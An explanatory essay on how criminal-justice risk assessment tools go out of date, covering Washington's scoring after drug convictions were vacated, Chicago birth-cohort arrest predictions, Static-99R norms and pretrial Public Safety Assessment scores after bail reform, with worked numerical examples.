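A vacated conviction can affect more than the criminal history items. The Washington State Department of Corrections' *Risk and Needs Assessment Process* (2026) requires staff to reassess a person within 30 days of an update to the conviction record and to update every item when they do. If the person has lost a job or started using drugs since the last assessment, the new level could be higher than the old one.

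### A worked example

The Washington ONE's weights are proprietary, so outsiders cannot recalculate a score. The weights of the static tool from 2007 are public and can illustrate how removing a conviction changes a formula's score.

Take the man of 35 from the earlier example, a high drug risk with scores of 70 (any felony), 39 (property/violent) and 25 (violent). Suppose that, of his two drug felonies, the current one is for dealing and the earlier one was for possession, and a court vacates the earlier conviction. With that felony's weights of 6 and −2 gone, his first two scores become

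70 − 6 = 64 and 39 + 2 = 41

with no change in the violent score. The cut-off for high drug risk is 64, so he stays where he is.

But the vacated conviction also led to his first commitment to the department. If staff remove that commitment as well, his current one becomes his first, and he loses another 2, 1 and 1 points. If both his recorded violations happened while he was under supervision for possession, staff might remove those too.

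| What staff remove | Any felony | Property/violent | Violent | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 70 | 39 | 25 | High drug |
| The possession conviction | 64 | 41 | 25 | High drug |
| The conviction and the commitment | 62 | 40 | 24 | Moderate |
| The conviction, the commitment and both violations | 52 | 34 | 22 | Low |

The same court order could therefore leave him at high, moderate or low risk, depending on how staff treat the entries that followed from the conviction. The department's guide covers the conviction but not those entries.

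Because of the negative weight, vacating a conviction can raise a person's risk level. For example, a man of 25 on his second commitment, with one felony assault and one earlier conviction for possession, would score 56, 37 and 28, which is low risk. If a court vacates the possession conviction, his property/violent score rises to 39, or to 38 if the commitment is also removed. The cut-off for moderate risk is 38, so he becomes a moderate risk in either case.

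That could not happen in the same way with the revised static tool, which had no negative weights. The revision also dropped the count of violations and counted sentencings instead of commitments. The Washington ONE's results depend on weights that the public cannot see. Neither example shows how often people change level.

New convictions have also changed. The 2007 formula adds 3 points to the any-felony score for a drug misdemeanour, half as many as for a drug felony. Someone convicted of possession in 2024 would therefore score lower than someone convicted of it in 2020, even if no court ever vacated a conviction.

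### Prison admissions before and after the ruling

There is some evidence that *Blake* changed less in practice than its legal reach would suggest. Ursino and Hamilton, in *Decarceration and public safety in Washington State* (2025), analyzed monthly state data using an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend past an event and compares it with what happened. Prison admissions fell sharply when the pandemic began in March 2020, but the ruling had limited direct effects on them. Felony drug enforcement fell after *Blake*, without a measurable shift in returns to prison. Hamilton is not a complete outsider, having led the development of the Washington ONE, but the study is about admissions and does not test that tool.

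This would be fairly reassuring if Washington judged its models by returns to prison, but the models predict felony convictions. Only 41.7% of felony sentences led to prison in the 2024 fiscal year, so large numbers of possession cases could disappear from the models' outcome with little effect on prison admissions.

The timing also makes the ruling's effect hard to isolate. The Columbian's *Washington felony sentences fell by 47% in 5 years* cites a review of the ten months from March 2020, when new prosecutions fell by 23% and prison admissions by 44%. Admissions were therefore already low when the court ruled. The backlog of criminal cases also grew, from 2,000 in 2019 to 16,000 at the end of 2020. This affects measures of reoffending, because some people who had committed new felonies would have been counted as not reoffending if their cases were still unresolved when the institute's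 one-year allowance for court cases ran out. An analyst who found fewer new felonies among people released around 2020 would have to separate the effects of slow courts and the changed law from any change in behaviour.

### Reassessed levels and the norming period

The department has used the word "drift" in a different sense. When it introduced the Washington ONE, it began a "norming period" of at least two years to keep operations stable during the change of tools. Staff reassessed people regularly, but a person's first level stayed in force unless their conviction record had a new entry or they newly came under the department's authority. Saxe and colleagues call it drift when a person's reassessed level differs from the level still in use. By the end of 2021, the two levels differed for 12.8% of people supervised in the community and 17.4% of prisoners.

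One person in their report started out at low risk, with only a past alcohol problem on file. Nearly a year later, after several violations involving drugs and failure to report, a reassessment using the same formula but different answers put that person at high drug risk. But in the community, nearly three-quarters of the people whose level changed were reassessed to a lower one. In prison, Black and Hispanic people were more likely than white people to be reassessed to a higher level.

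The reassessed levels appeared to predict reoffending in the first year after release better than the ones in use, although differences in supervision could have affected the comparison. The department could correct this kind of mismatch by using the newer levels, but that would not help with temporal drift, because a reassessment applies the same weights. If a past drug felony now predicts reoffending less strongly than it did in the training data, the formula will give it too many points however recently the case manager filled in the form.

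The department brought together a working group in January 2023 to discuss ending the norming period. Its February 2026 policy still allows a reassessment to change the official level only after the conviction record has been updated.

### Version 2.0

In June 2022 the department hired Hamilton, by then at the University of Nebraska Omaha, to update the tool. According to Bagdon-Cox and Adams, the planned analyses included how sentencing changes since 2016 affect the scoring of criminal history, as well as racial and gender disparities and overall accuracy. In ARC Lab's *Washington offender needs evaluation 2.0*, Hamilton's group describes a two-year project for 2024 and 2025 that includes "dynamic criminal history measures". The work was still going on in April 2026. Hamilton was evaluating whether the current tool was still the most predictive one, as the law requires, and developing an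 extra module for domestic violence, according to the Washington State Department of Corrections' *Case Management Services* (2026).

Outcome data from after the change in the law take years to collect. For people who entered the community in July 2023, when the current statute took effect, the data will not be complete until July 2027 under the institute's four-year rule, or July 2026 with a two-year follow-up.

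The developers could also delete simple possession from the older data, both as a past conviction and as an outcome. If the new tool then ignored possession convictions in every new case, scores would not depend on whether a court had vacated them yet, and people from different counties would be scored alike. The developers would still need a rule for old commitments and violations that followed from possession. They would also lose some information about who is likely to reoffend, though judging by the 2001 and 2002 figures, a drug record mostly predicted another drug conviction.

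## Arrest predictions across Chicago birth cohorts

Washington's analysts compared people released in different years, whose ages and criminal records also differed. In *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) compared people in Chicago at the same ages who were born about a decade apart. They trained models to predict arrest using data on people born from 1979 to 1988, then applied them to people born in the mid-1990s. The models greatly overestimated how many of the younger people the police would arrest. The researchers call this cohort bias, meaning a systematic gap between a younger birth cohort's actual arrests and those predicted by a model trained on an older cohort.

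### The two cohorts

The data come from the Project on Human Development in Chicago Neighborhoods, which began in the mid-1990s with about 6,200 children from 80 neighbourhoods. In 2012 and 2013, researchers went back to a random sample from four of the original seven age groups and interviewed 1,057 people, 63% of those eligible (Sampson, Kirk and Bucci, 2022, *Cohort Profile*). The younger cohort is the 378 people who were infants when the project started, and the older cohort is the 679 who were then about 9, 12 or 15. The researchers matched everyone's name and date of birth to Illinois arrest records from 1995 to 2020.

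The models predict whether police arrested a person between the ages of 17 and 24. The basic model uses classic risk factors: sex, race, self-control in adolescence, whether the family received welfare, and the caregiver's marital status and immigrant generation. The full model has 35 inputs, including aggression, household income, parents' education and the neighbourhood's rates of poverty and violent crime. Inputs that can change over time were measured at about the same ages in both cohorts.

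The basic model is a logistic regression, which gives each input a weight and converts the weighted total into a probability. The full model is a lasso, a version of regression that shrinks the weights to avoid fitting chance patterns. Montana and colleagues also tried two other methods and got similar results.

### How a slope of 0.53 becomes an error of 89%

| Model | AUC, older cohort | AUC, younger cohort | Slope, older cohort | Slope, younger cohort | Overprediction, younger cohort |
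| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 0.726 | 0.669 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 89% |
| Full | 0.730 | 0.712 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 56% |

To get the slopes, the researchers fitted a straight line through zero:

observed arrest rate = slope × predicted probability

A slope of 1 means the predictions are right on average. With a slope of 0.53, people with a predicted probability of 40% have an arrest rate of about 0.53 × 40% = 21%. The prediction is 1 ÷ 0.53 = 1.89 times the observed rate, or 89% too high. The full model has a slope of 0.64, so its predictions are 1 ÷ 0.64 = 1.56 times the observed rate, or 56% too high.

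Fitting a single line assumes the same proportional error at every level of risk, and the fitting method gives more weight to people with high predictions. The 89% is therefore not exactly the ratio of predicted to actual arrests in the whole younger cohort. It is also not comparable with the "calibration slope" in most medical papers, which is defined differently.

The full model's predictions were more than 50% too high, but its AUC fell by only 0.018, slightly more than the 0.014 drop in the Washington institute's validation test.

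Montana and colleagues also tested the ranking more directly by training new models on the younger cohort and comparing the quarter of people these placed at highest risk with the quarter chosen by the old models. Across eight comparisons, the two groups overlapped by 53% on average, ranging from 44% to 64%. Chance would give 25%. A programme with places for the riskiest quarter of the younger cohort would therefore fill nearly half of those places with different people if it used the old model instead of the new one.

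Some of that mismatch may be noise, because the new models were trained on only 378 people. As a benchmark, the researchers ranked the older cohort using different methods and sets of inputs, and the top quarters of the rankings overlapped by 65% to 98%. But those models were all trained on the same people, so the benchmark leaves out variation from training on a different sample. Training two models on separate halves of the older cohort would have been a better comparison.

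### Race, prior arrests and high-risk groups

The models overpredicted arrest in all three racial and ethnic groups the researchers examined. The overprediction figures below are calculated from the slopes in the same way as before.

| Group | Slope, basic model | Overprediction | Slope, full model | Overprediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White and other | 0.45 | 122% | 0.56 | 79% |
| Black | 0.60 | 67% | 0.70 | 43% |
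| Latino | 0.49 | 104% | 0.62 | 61% |

On the older cohort, the slopes for these groups were all between 0.95 and 1.1. A tool can therefore be well calibrated for every racial group when it is built and badly calibrated for all of them ten years later. An audit that only compares racial groups could miss this. The proportional error was smallest for Black participants, but their predicted risk was higher, so their error in percentage points could still be larger.

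Most tools in the justice system rely heavily on criminal history, which the models above leave out. When Montana and colleagues added whether a person was arrested at 17 or 18 and predicted arrest from 19 to 24, the slopes rose to 0.60 for the basic model and 0.74 for the full one, but the models still overpredicted by about 67% and 35%. The improvement makes sense, because fewer of the younger people had an early arrest and the model gave lower scores to those without one. Using arrests from 17 to 21 or juvenile arrests from 10 to 16 instead gave similar results.

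The error might also have come mainly from people at low risk, so the researchers looked separately at people with very low self-control and at the quarter with the highest predicted risk. They found overprediction in both groups. The self-control check is weak on its own because it includes only people more than two standard deviations from the average, probably a few dozen at most.

### Why lowering every prediction does not repair the model

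A logistic regression works with the log-odds of the outcome, which is the logarithm of the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The intercept, b₀, sets the overall level, and the other coefficients are the weights of the risk factors. Under pure label shift, a new base rate moves everyone's log-odds by the same amount, so an analyst could repair the model by changing only the intercept.

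Montana and colleagues tested this by fitting the basic model separately to each cohort. These are some of the results:

| Term | Older cohort | Younger cohort | p-value of the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intercept | −0.77 | −1.70 | below 0.001 |
| Caregiver a first-generation immigrant | −0.50 | 0.45 | 0.001 |
| Caregiver divorced, separated or widowed | −0.10 | 0.45 | 0.002 |
| Caregiver single | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.007 |
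| Family on welfare | 0.21 | −0.11 | 0.07 |
| Male | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Low self-control | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.88 |

The intercept fell by 0.93. If nothing else had changed, subtracting 0.93 from everyone's log-odds would have fixed the model, turning a prediction of 50% into 28% and one of 20% into 9%. But this correction doesn't change how the model ranks people. The old model would still give lower scores to children of first-generation immigrants, although being one was associated with a higher risk of arrest in the younger cohort. It would also still give higher scores to children whose families had been on welfare, although this no longer predicted arrest. Correcting these concept shifts requires estimating the weights again (see *Correcting for drift*).

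The weight for low self-control hardly changed, so self-control still helped predict who within a cohort would be arrested. But people with the same level of self-control no longer had the same probability of arrest across cohorts. According to Harvard Gazette's *Best predictor of arrest rates?* (2021), people born in the 1980s with high self-control had about the same arrest rates as people born in the 1990s with low self-control. The same article reports an even larger change among children from disadvantaged families. About 70% of those born in the 1980s had been arrested by their mid-20s, compared with about a quarter of those born in the mid-1990s.

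The evidence that the weights changed is fairly strong. Five of the ten risk-factor coefficients differed between the cohorts at the 10% significance level, when chance alone would produce about one. The evidence about any particular factor is weaker, because Montana and colleagues found that the set of coefficients that changed depended on the other variables in the model. They also added census data about each person's neighbourhood at ages 9, 13 and 17, hoping to capture the social change, but this did not reduce the error.

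### Less crime or less policing?

An arrest depends on both a person's behaviour and a police officer's decision, and both changed in Chicago. In *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories*, Neil, Sampson and Nagin (2021) compared older and younger birth cohorts in a study of 1,057 people. Between the ages of 17 and 24, the older cohort had 1.156 arrests per person and the younger cohort 0.614. The gap grew when the researchers adjusted for sex, race, family welfare, self-control and immigrant generation, so differences in these factors did not explain it.

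Neil and colleagues sorted people into three groups by how often police arrested them over time. The group with almost no arrests included 74% of the older cohort and 88% of the younger. The most frequently arrested group included 4.9% of the older cohort, with an average of 10.9 arrests each, and 3.7% of the younger, with an average of 8.1. Almost all of that difference in average arrests came from drug arrests, which fell from 3.7 per person to 1.3, while arrests for violence and property crime barely changed.

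Multiplying each group's share of the cohort by its arrest rates gives a rough picture for everyone:

| Type of charge | Arrests per person, older cohort | Arrests per person, younger cohort | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drugs | 0.35 | 0.11 | 68% |
| Property | 0.27 | 0.15 | 46% |
| Violence | 0.20 | 0.14 | 31% |

Drug arrests depend heavily on police policy, and arrests fell most where a change in policing would have the most effect. Sampson told the Harvard Gazette in *New factor in predicting who becomes criminal* (2026) that drug arrests in Chicago fell by 70% between 1995 and 2021 while drug use stayed flat, so the fall reflects a change in recording. In an essay for Vital City, he puts the fall at 90% by 2020. Arrests for public disorder fell by more than 90%.

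Behaviour seems to have changed as well. Sampson also reports that the older cohorts were about twice as likely to use a gun, and officers have less discretion over arrests for violence than for drugs. Neil and colleagues list possible causes, including the replacement of segregated public housing, local organizing against violence, and smartphones, which may have kept teenagers off the street. They did not test which mattered.

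A separate 2021 study by Neil and Sampson estimated that changes in law enforcement explained about half of the difference in arrests between the cohorts. This split can only be approximate, because more crime can lead a city to police more aggressively, and heavy policing may in turn affect crime. Montana and colleagues found nearly the same overprediction when they removed drug arrests from the outcome, so drug enforcement can't be the whole explanation. Other kinds of policing could still have contributed, since arrests for disorder and other minor offences remained in the data. Removing drug arrests is also a limited test because the models predict only whether a person has any arrest, and many people with drug arrests probably had other arrests too.

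In *Crime and the Criminologists*, a Washington Free Beacon review of Sampson's book *Marked by Time*, Charles Fain Lehman objects that if arrests fall across society, each person's risk of arrest automatically falls too, whether or not anyone commits fewer crimes. This is a good objection to using the Chicago results as evidence about character, which is the use Lehman criticises. It matters less for the finding about prediction, because a model that forecasts arrest is wrong whatever made arrests rarer. The cause matters more when a judge treats the score as a measure of danger. If only policing had changed, the younger cohorts would be just as dangerous as the older ones, and lowering their scores would correct the arrest forecasts without reflecting any change in behaviour.

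### How far the Chicago results apply

The participants grew up in one city during an unusually large fall in arrests. Their arrest records cover only Illinois, where 88% of them still lived in 2012 and 2013. Missing arrests from other states would affect the comparison if one cohort had moved away more than the other. The younger cohort is also small, so the exact size of the error is uncertain, but an overprediction of 56% or 89% would be hard to attribute to chance alone.

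A more serious limit is that the sample comes from the general population. Only 381 of the 1,057 people had been arrested by the end of 2020, whereas courts and probation departments mostly score people who already have an arrest. Montana and colleagues call for similar tests on people with arrests or convictions. In Washington, where the data do cover convicted people, reoffending within each risk level fell between 1995 and 2014, but by much less than the Chicago figures would suggest. The 89% is best read as the error of a model that relies on childhood and family background during a period of rapid change, not as an estimate for a typical probation tool.

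Montana and colleagues recommend updating models more often, but this can achieve only so much for a model like theirs, because it takes eight years to learn whether police arrest someone between 17 and 24. A developer working in 2020 could use complete data only for people born by about 1995, while the 17-year-olds of 2020 were born in about 2003. That eight-year gap is within the range of 6 to 17 years that separates the Chicago cohorts. A shorter prediction period would narrow this gap but would miss later arrests.

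A developer also can't assume that an old model will always predict too much crime. The younger cohort reached its late teens and twenties around Chicago's 2016 and 2021 spikes in gun homicides, and Montana and colleagues note that many of the downward trends have since stalled or reversed. Lowering every score in advance to allow for falling crime could therefore make later predictions less accurate.

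### Static-99 and the rates behind each score

Tools for predicting sexual reoffending, which apply to people already charged or convicted, have a longer record of going out of date. The best known is Static-99, a short scale for men based on factors such as age and earlier sexual offences. Its developers publish norms, tables of the percentage of men with each score who reoffend within a set period. In 2009 they reported that later samples did not match the original norms from 2000, and suggested this was because reoffending had fallen since the 1970s and 1980s. That autumn, as *Alice In Actuarial-Land* describes, they replaced the scale with Static-99R, which had new norms and treated age differently. Helmus, Thornton and colleagues (2012), in *Improving the predictive accuracy of Static-99 and Static-2002 with older sex offenders*, explain that the old scale tended to overestimate risk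 for older men. In data on 8,390 men, the new age weights ranked them by risk only slightly better than the old ones.

In *Absolute recidivism rates predicted by Static-99R and Static-2002R* (2012), Helmus, Hanson and colleagues combined 23 samples totalling 8,106 men. Static-99R ranked men by risk about equally well across the samples, but men with the same score reoffended at widely different rates from one sample to another. In *Testing the Static-99R as a Global Screen* (2020), Sandbukt, Skardhamar and colleagues found that it ranked people with similar accuracy in Norway, although only 29 of the 858 people in the study committed a new sexual offence.

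Lee and Hanson updated the norms in 2021, using 12 samples of ordinary correctional cases. Palo Alto University's *Can evaluators be confident in the relative-risk differences implied by Static-99R scores?* summarizes their results. The five-year rate fell from 5.6% to 4.6% for a score of 2 and from 20.5% to 17.6% for a score of 6. A score of 6 carried 3.7 times the risk of a score of 2 under the old norms and 3.8 times under the new ones. In a logistic regression on the total score, the intercept varied between samples, but the slope varied no more than would be expected by chance.

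This is close to the situation in which changing one number repairs a model, but the Chicago models were not in that situation. The two results conflict less than they seem to because Lee and Hanson tested the total score, where a change in one item can offset a change in another, while Montana and colleagues compared the weight of each risk factor separately. Static-99R also relies largely on age and past offences, not on family circumstances such as welfare or a caregiver's marital status.

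Reoffending rates can differ between samples for reasons other than drift. Helmus (2021), in *Estimating the Probability of Sexual Recidivism*, describes studies from California and Texas in which men reoffended at about half the rate the norms predicted, and one from Minnesota in which they reoffended at less than half that rate. Reoffending may have fallen, or the records may have missed some sexual offences, for example when a parole board sent a man back to prison and his file listed only "parole revocation". In earlier work, Helmus found that the year of release did not meaningfully explain why rates differed between samples. The length of follow-up also matters. In *Long Term Recidivism Rates Among Individuals at High Risk to Sexually Reoffend*, the norms were too high after 5 and 10 years but close to the observed rates after 15 and 20.

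There is nevertheless evidence of a long decline in sexual reoffending in Canada. According to Université Laval, a review of 185 studies found an average rate of 23% for 1940 to 1979 and about 7% today. Lussier and McCuish (2024) suggest in *Revisiting the sexual recidivism drop in Canada and the United States* that changes in research methods may have produced some of this apparent fall.

Civil commitment, which keeps a person locked up after their sentence ends, often depends on the probability of reoffending itself, so a stable ranking is not enough. In Washington State, the person must be more likely than not to reoffend, meaning a probability above 50%. The scale's manual, *Static-99R & Static-2002R Evaluators' Workbook* (Helmus, Lee and colleagues, 2021), has one table for ordinary cases and another for groups that officials had already selected as high risk. For a man with a score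 of 7, the projected 20-year reoffending rate is 40% in the first table and 51% in the second.

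## Bail reform and tools trained on the old system

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the accused person goes home or waits in jail until the case ends. Many courts now give the judge a risk score, and many have also changed their bail rules so that fewer people wait in jail. Koepke and Robinson (2018), in *Danger Ahead*, argue that these two changes can work against each other. The scores are based on data about people released under the old rules, so they may overstate risks that the new rules have reduced. Koepke and Robinson call such scores "zombie predictions".

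### The Public Safety Assessment

Much of the debate concerns the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the funder Arnold Ventures introduced in 2012. According to The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray*, two researchers analyzed nearly 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions to find factors that would predict risk anywhere in the country. APPR's *PSA Research Summary* (2021) lists three outcomes that the tool predicts, all before the case ends: a missed court date, a new arrest, and a new arrest on a violent charge. (APPR, or Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, helps courts use the tool.)

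The inputs are age and facts from court records, as Severson and Ferguson (2024), in *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, set out:

- For a missed court date: a pending charge, any earlier conviction, missed court dates in the past two years, and older missed dates.
- For a new crime: age, a pending charge, recent missed court dates, a past sentence of incarceration, and earlier misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions.
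- For a new violent crime: a violent current charge, being 20 or younger with such a charge, a pending charge, any earlier conviction, and earlier violent convictions.

The tool gives two scores from 1 to 6, based on the national data, for the risk of missed court dates and the risk of new crime. It also gives a yes-or-no flag for violence. Each court draws up its own grid to turn the two scores into a recommendation, such as release without conditions or release under close supervision.

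### From old data to zombie predictions

Koepke and Robinson begin their argument with the conditions under which people in the training data were released. Many had to remember a court date for weeks or months without a reminder or any help getting there. A court that now sends text messages and offers support services may find that people with the same records turn up more often. If so, in the notation used earlier, P(Y | X) has fallen while X has stayed the same, which is concept shift. The tool has no input for reminders, so its scores do not change. A judge who trusts them may jail or closely supervise people the reform was meant to help.

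Each reform has to be checked separately to see whether it lowers risk. The Appeal cites studies in which text reminders cut missed court dates by as much as 25%. But *Dollars and Sense in Cook County*, a 2020 report from Loyola University Chicago, cites an evaluation of a supervised release programme that had no effect on missed court dates or new arrests. It also describes a Philadelphia policy against cash bail for 25 non-violent offences, after which pretrial detention fell by 22% with no increase in missed court dates or new charges. That result supports the policy, but it gives no reason to think the old predictions had become too high. The zombie argument is therefore more convincing for missed court dates after a court introduces reminders than for new crimes after a court releases more people.

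### When reminders help only some people

Suppose a tool gives 500 released people a high score and 500 a low score. In each group, half have a phone number on file with the court. Before the reform, 40% of high scorers and 12% of low scorers missed a court date, and these rates were the same for people with and without a number on file. The court then starts sending text reminders, which halve the rates for people with a number on file and don't change them for the others.

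| Group (250 people each) | Tool's prediction | Missed a date before | Missed a date after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High score, phone | 40% | 100 | 50 (20%) |
| High score, no phone | 40% | 100 | 100 (40%) |
| Low score, phone | 12% | 30 | 15 (6%) |
| Low score, no phone | 12% | 30 | 30 (12%) |
| Everyone | 26% | 260 | 195 (19.5%) |

The tool still predicts that 260 people will miss a court date, a third too many. Its AUC barely changes, from 0.68 to 0.67, so checking only how well it ranks people would not reveal the problem.

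An analyst could recalibrate the tool by lowering its predictions to the new averages, 30% for high scorers and 9% for low scorers. The totals would then be right, but the predictions would be wrong for both high and low scorers, with or without phones. High scorers with phones have a risk of 20%, and those without still have a risk of 40%. If the court offers extra help to anyone whose predicted risk is above 35%, recalibration would take that help away from high scorers without phones, who still need it. To fix this, the developers would have to add an input for whether a person has a phone, which didn't help predict risk in the old data.

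### The people who stayed in jail

Someone who stays in jail until the case ends cannot skip court or commit a crime in the community, so the outcome the tool predicts is missing. According to APPR, analysts scored everyone booked into the jail in Pierce County, Washington, in 2017 and 2018 and found that 36% had stayed in detention, and that people with higher scores were more likely to do so. Severson and Ferguson had to leave out 9,901 cases from Bernalillo County, New Mexico, because the defendant had spent no time in the community.

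Let R = 1 stand for release and R = 0 for detention. The risk for everyone with inputs X is

P(Y | X) = P(R = 1 | X) × P(Y | X, R = 1) + P(R = 0 | X) × P(Y | X, R = 0)

Nobody can observe whether people held in jail would have missed court if released. In a county with Pierce County's release rate, judges would release 64 of 100 people with the same score. If 16 of those 64 (25%) missed a court date, the true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 16%, if none of the other 36 would have missed one, to 52%, if all of them would have. A developer who uses 25% for the whole group is assuming that the people in jail would have missed court at the same rate as those released.

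That assumption may be wrong in a way that weakens Koepke and Robinson's conclusion. Judges hear things that the PSA leaves out, such as a threat to a witness. If they jailed the more dangerous people at each score, the defendants released under a reform will be riskier than the tool predicts. But if people stayed in jail because they could not afford bail, they may have been no riskier than those who paid. We cannot tell from the old data which is closer to the truth, so a tool trained on them could overestimate or underestimate risk after a reform.

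### Performative prediction

The score can also change the outcome. A judge may order closer supervision for someone with a high score, which may prevent a missed court date. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) named this effect, in which using a model changes the outcomes it predicts, much as the lender's rule about shoes changed what borrowers wore.

They write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results when people use a model with parameters θ. Retraining the model on those cases gives

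θₙₑₓₜ = the θ′ that minimizes the average error of model θ′ on cases from D(θ)

A model is "performatively stable" if retraining it on data collected while it is in use produces the same model. Repeated retraining settles on a stable model if changes in the model have only a weak effect on outcomes and certain other mathematical conditions hold.

If a county responds strongly to a model's predictions, the predictions may never settle, even with repeated retraining. Suppose that without help, 40% of group A and 25% of group B miss court, and that help halves either rate. The county has enough staff to help only one group. The model ranks A as riskier, so A gets the help and its rate falls to 20%. After retraining, the model ranks B as riskier at 25%, so the county moves the help to B. A's rate returns to 40%, B's falls to 12.5%, and the next retraining moves the help back to A. Newer data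 alone would not solve this. The developers would also need to record who received help and estimate what would have happened without it.

Moore, Ferguson and Guerin (2023), in *How accurate are rebuttable presumptions of pretrial dangerousness?*, note that detention causes people to lose jobs and housing and makes them more likely to commit crimes later. A high risk score that leads to detention could therefore help create the criminal record that a later model learns from.

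### Violence flags in Cook County

Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, seems at first to be an example of zombie predictions. Its main bond court adopted the PSA in 2015, and in September 2017 the chief judge ordered judges to set the least restrictive conditions that would protect safety and bring people back to court. The Appeal compared the PSA's training figures with the county's results from October 2017 to December 2018. Of people with the highest score for new crime, 55% had been rearrested in the training data, while 24% faced new charges in Cook County. For violence, the figures were 7% and about 1%.

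The Circuit Court of Cook County's *Model Bond Court Dashboard* extends the count to March 2019. By then, 1.1% of released people with a violence flag had faced a new violent charge, compared with 0.6% of those without one. Flagged people made up 4.1% of those released. If that share also held for the 24,504 people released in the first 15 months, about 1,000 of them had a flag, and about 11 of those faced a new violent charge. That is too few to say precisely how much riskier the flagged people were, but their rate was still well below 7%.

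Much of the gap may come from what the county counted. The PSA predicts arrests, while the court counted cases that prosecutors filed. Elsewhere on the dashboard, the court defines violent charges as four offences: murder and non-negligent manslaughter, forcible rape, robbery and aggravated battery. According to the *Cook County Bail Report*, when the Chicago Tribune added domestic violence, battery and simple assault, the share of all released defendants with a new violent offence rose from 0.6% to 2.4%. The report dismisses the increase as insignificant, but it is fourfold. If the same multiple applied to flagged people, their rate would be over 4%, which would close more than half of the gap.

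The court's method also lowered the numbers in other ways. It counted only the first new charge, according to ABA Journal's *Number of crimes committed by released arrestees jumped after Chicago-area bail reform*, so it could miss a robbery that followed a theft. Its dashboard also included people whose cases were still open, some of whom had left jail only recently and could still be charged with a new crime.

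Place matters too, as the rates for high-risk people elsewhere suggest:

| Place and period | Group | New violent offence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PSA training data | Highest violence score | 7% |
| Kentucky, 2013–14 | Violence flag | 3% |
| Cook County, 2017–19 | Violence flag | 1.1% |
| New Jersey, 2018 | Highest risk category | 14% |
| Bernalillo County, 2017–23 | Violence flag | 8.7% |

These groups do not match exactly. In Bernalillo County, for example, the flag covers the top two of six violence scores, so flagged people there should be somewhat less risky than those with the highest score alone. New Jersey also releases a larger share of defendants before trial (96%) than Cook County (84%) or Kentucky (69%). In Cook County, more than half of "high risk" defendants stayed in jail until their cases ended, and most of the others had to pay at least $2,000 or accept electronic monitoring.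 The 1.1% is therefore the rate among flagged people whom judges were willing to release, often under supervision, and the rate for everyone with a flag could be higher.

Isolating the effect of time requires comparing the same county before and after the reform. Loyola's researchers did this with a method that addressed criticisms of the court's own before-and-after report, including its unequal follow-up periods. The MacArthur Foundation's *Cook County bail reform had no effect on new criminal activity* summarizes their results. The share of released defendants with a new criminal case was 17% both before and after the order, and the share with a new violent case stayed at 3%. Missed court dates rose from 17% to 20%. So there is no sign that the 2017 order lowered the overall rates and made the PSA's predictions outdated. These averages could still hide a fall in risk among people with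 a given score if the order also led judges to release riskier people. Slower changes between the training period and 2017 may also have made the predictions less accurate, since arrests of young people in Chicago had been falling for years.

Illinois has since abolished cash bail, and differing definitions of violent crime still make rates hard to compare. CBS News found that 1% of more than 40,000 people released in the following two years faced a new violent charge, and contrasted this with Loyola's 3%. But CBS counted only a short list of serious crimes, much like the court's. The court, using its own list, had found a rate below 1% before cash bail ended, so the comparison with Loyola is not good evidence that violence fell.

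### Does the ranking survive?

Defenders of these tools can reply that a court mostly needs to know who is riskier than whom, and local tests often find that the PSA still ranks people reasonably well. Severson and Ferguson studied 22,387 felony cases in Bernalillo County from July 2017 to June 2023. The AUC was 0.66 for missed court dates and 0.64 for new crime, compared with 0.64 for both in a 2021 study of the same county. About 11% of people with the lowest missed-court score failed to appear, compared with 45% of those with the highest. But the newer sample covers most of the older study's period, so the stable AUC is weaker evidence than it would be if the samples were separate.

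Risk did change, but in the opposite direction from the one Koepke and Robinson feared. Before the pandemic, 19.7% of defendants missed a court date, compared with 29.7% in cases opened between March 2020 and early May 2023. Severson and Ferguson think the main cause was an order by the state's supreme court in March 2022, which required status hearings for defendants outside jail. The number of these hearings rose from 21 in 2017–2021 to 2,492 in 2022–2023.

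More hearings give people more chances to miss one. If someone has a 5% chance of missing any given hearing, independently of the others, the chance of missing at least one is

1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5% with four hearings, and 1 − 0.95⁷ = 30.2% with seven

The person is as reliable as before, but the tool's prediction is now far too low. The order cannot explain the whole increase, because the later period began two years before the order. The increase will also affect future scores, because a missed court date in the past two years is the strongest input to the missed-court score.

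The ranking is weakest for violence, where a false alarm can keep someone in jail. In Bernalillo County, the violence flag had an AUC of only 0.57. Moore and colleagues found that among released defendants there with the highest risk score and a violence flag, 7% faced a new violent felony charge and 71% faced no new charge. As with civil commitment, even a good ranking does not determine whether a 7% risk justifies locking someone up.

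The other reply is that a judge without a tool also relies on the past. Judges learn from years of cases under the old rules, and they never see how the people they jailed would have behaved if released. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) cites research in which tools predicted better than people. Unlike the PSA, a judge can take account of a reminder programme that started last month. But this helps only judges who know how well the programme is working, and Matthew DeMichele, who led the Kentucky study, told The Appeal that few judges know even their own court's rate of missed dates. Cook County's court sends judges quarterly reports of new-crime rates that include defendants' PSA scores, and these reports could help correct an outdated impression of the risk.

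A direct test of the zombie argument would compare people with the same score before and after a reform, using the same definition of each outcome. Severson and Ferguson come closest, but they compare only overall rates between periods. Their AUCs and their rates for each score combine all six years. Severson and colleagues' 2025 study was designed to test the PSA in new places, using 10,872 felony cases from two other New Mexico districts. It found that 90% of people with the lowest missed-court score appeared in court, compared with 48.5% of those with the highest.

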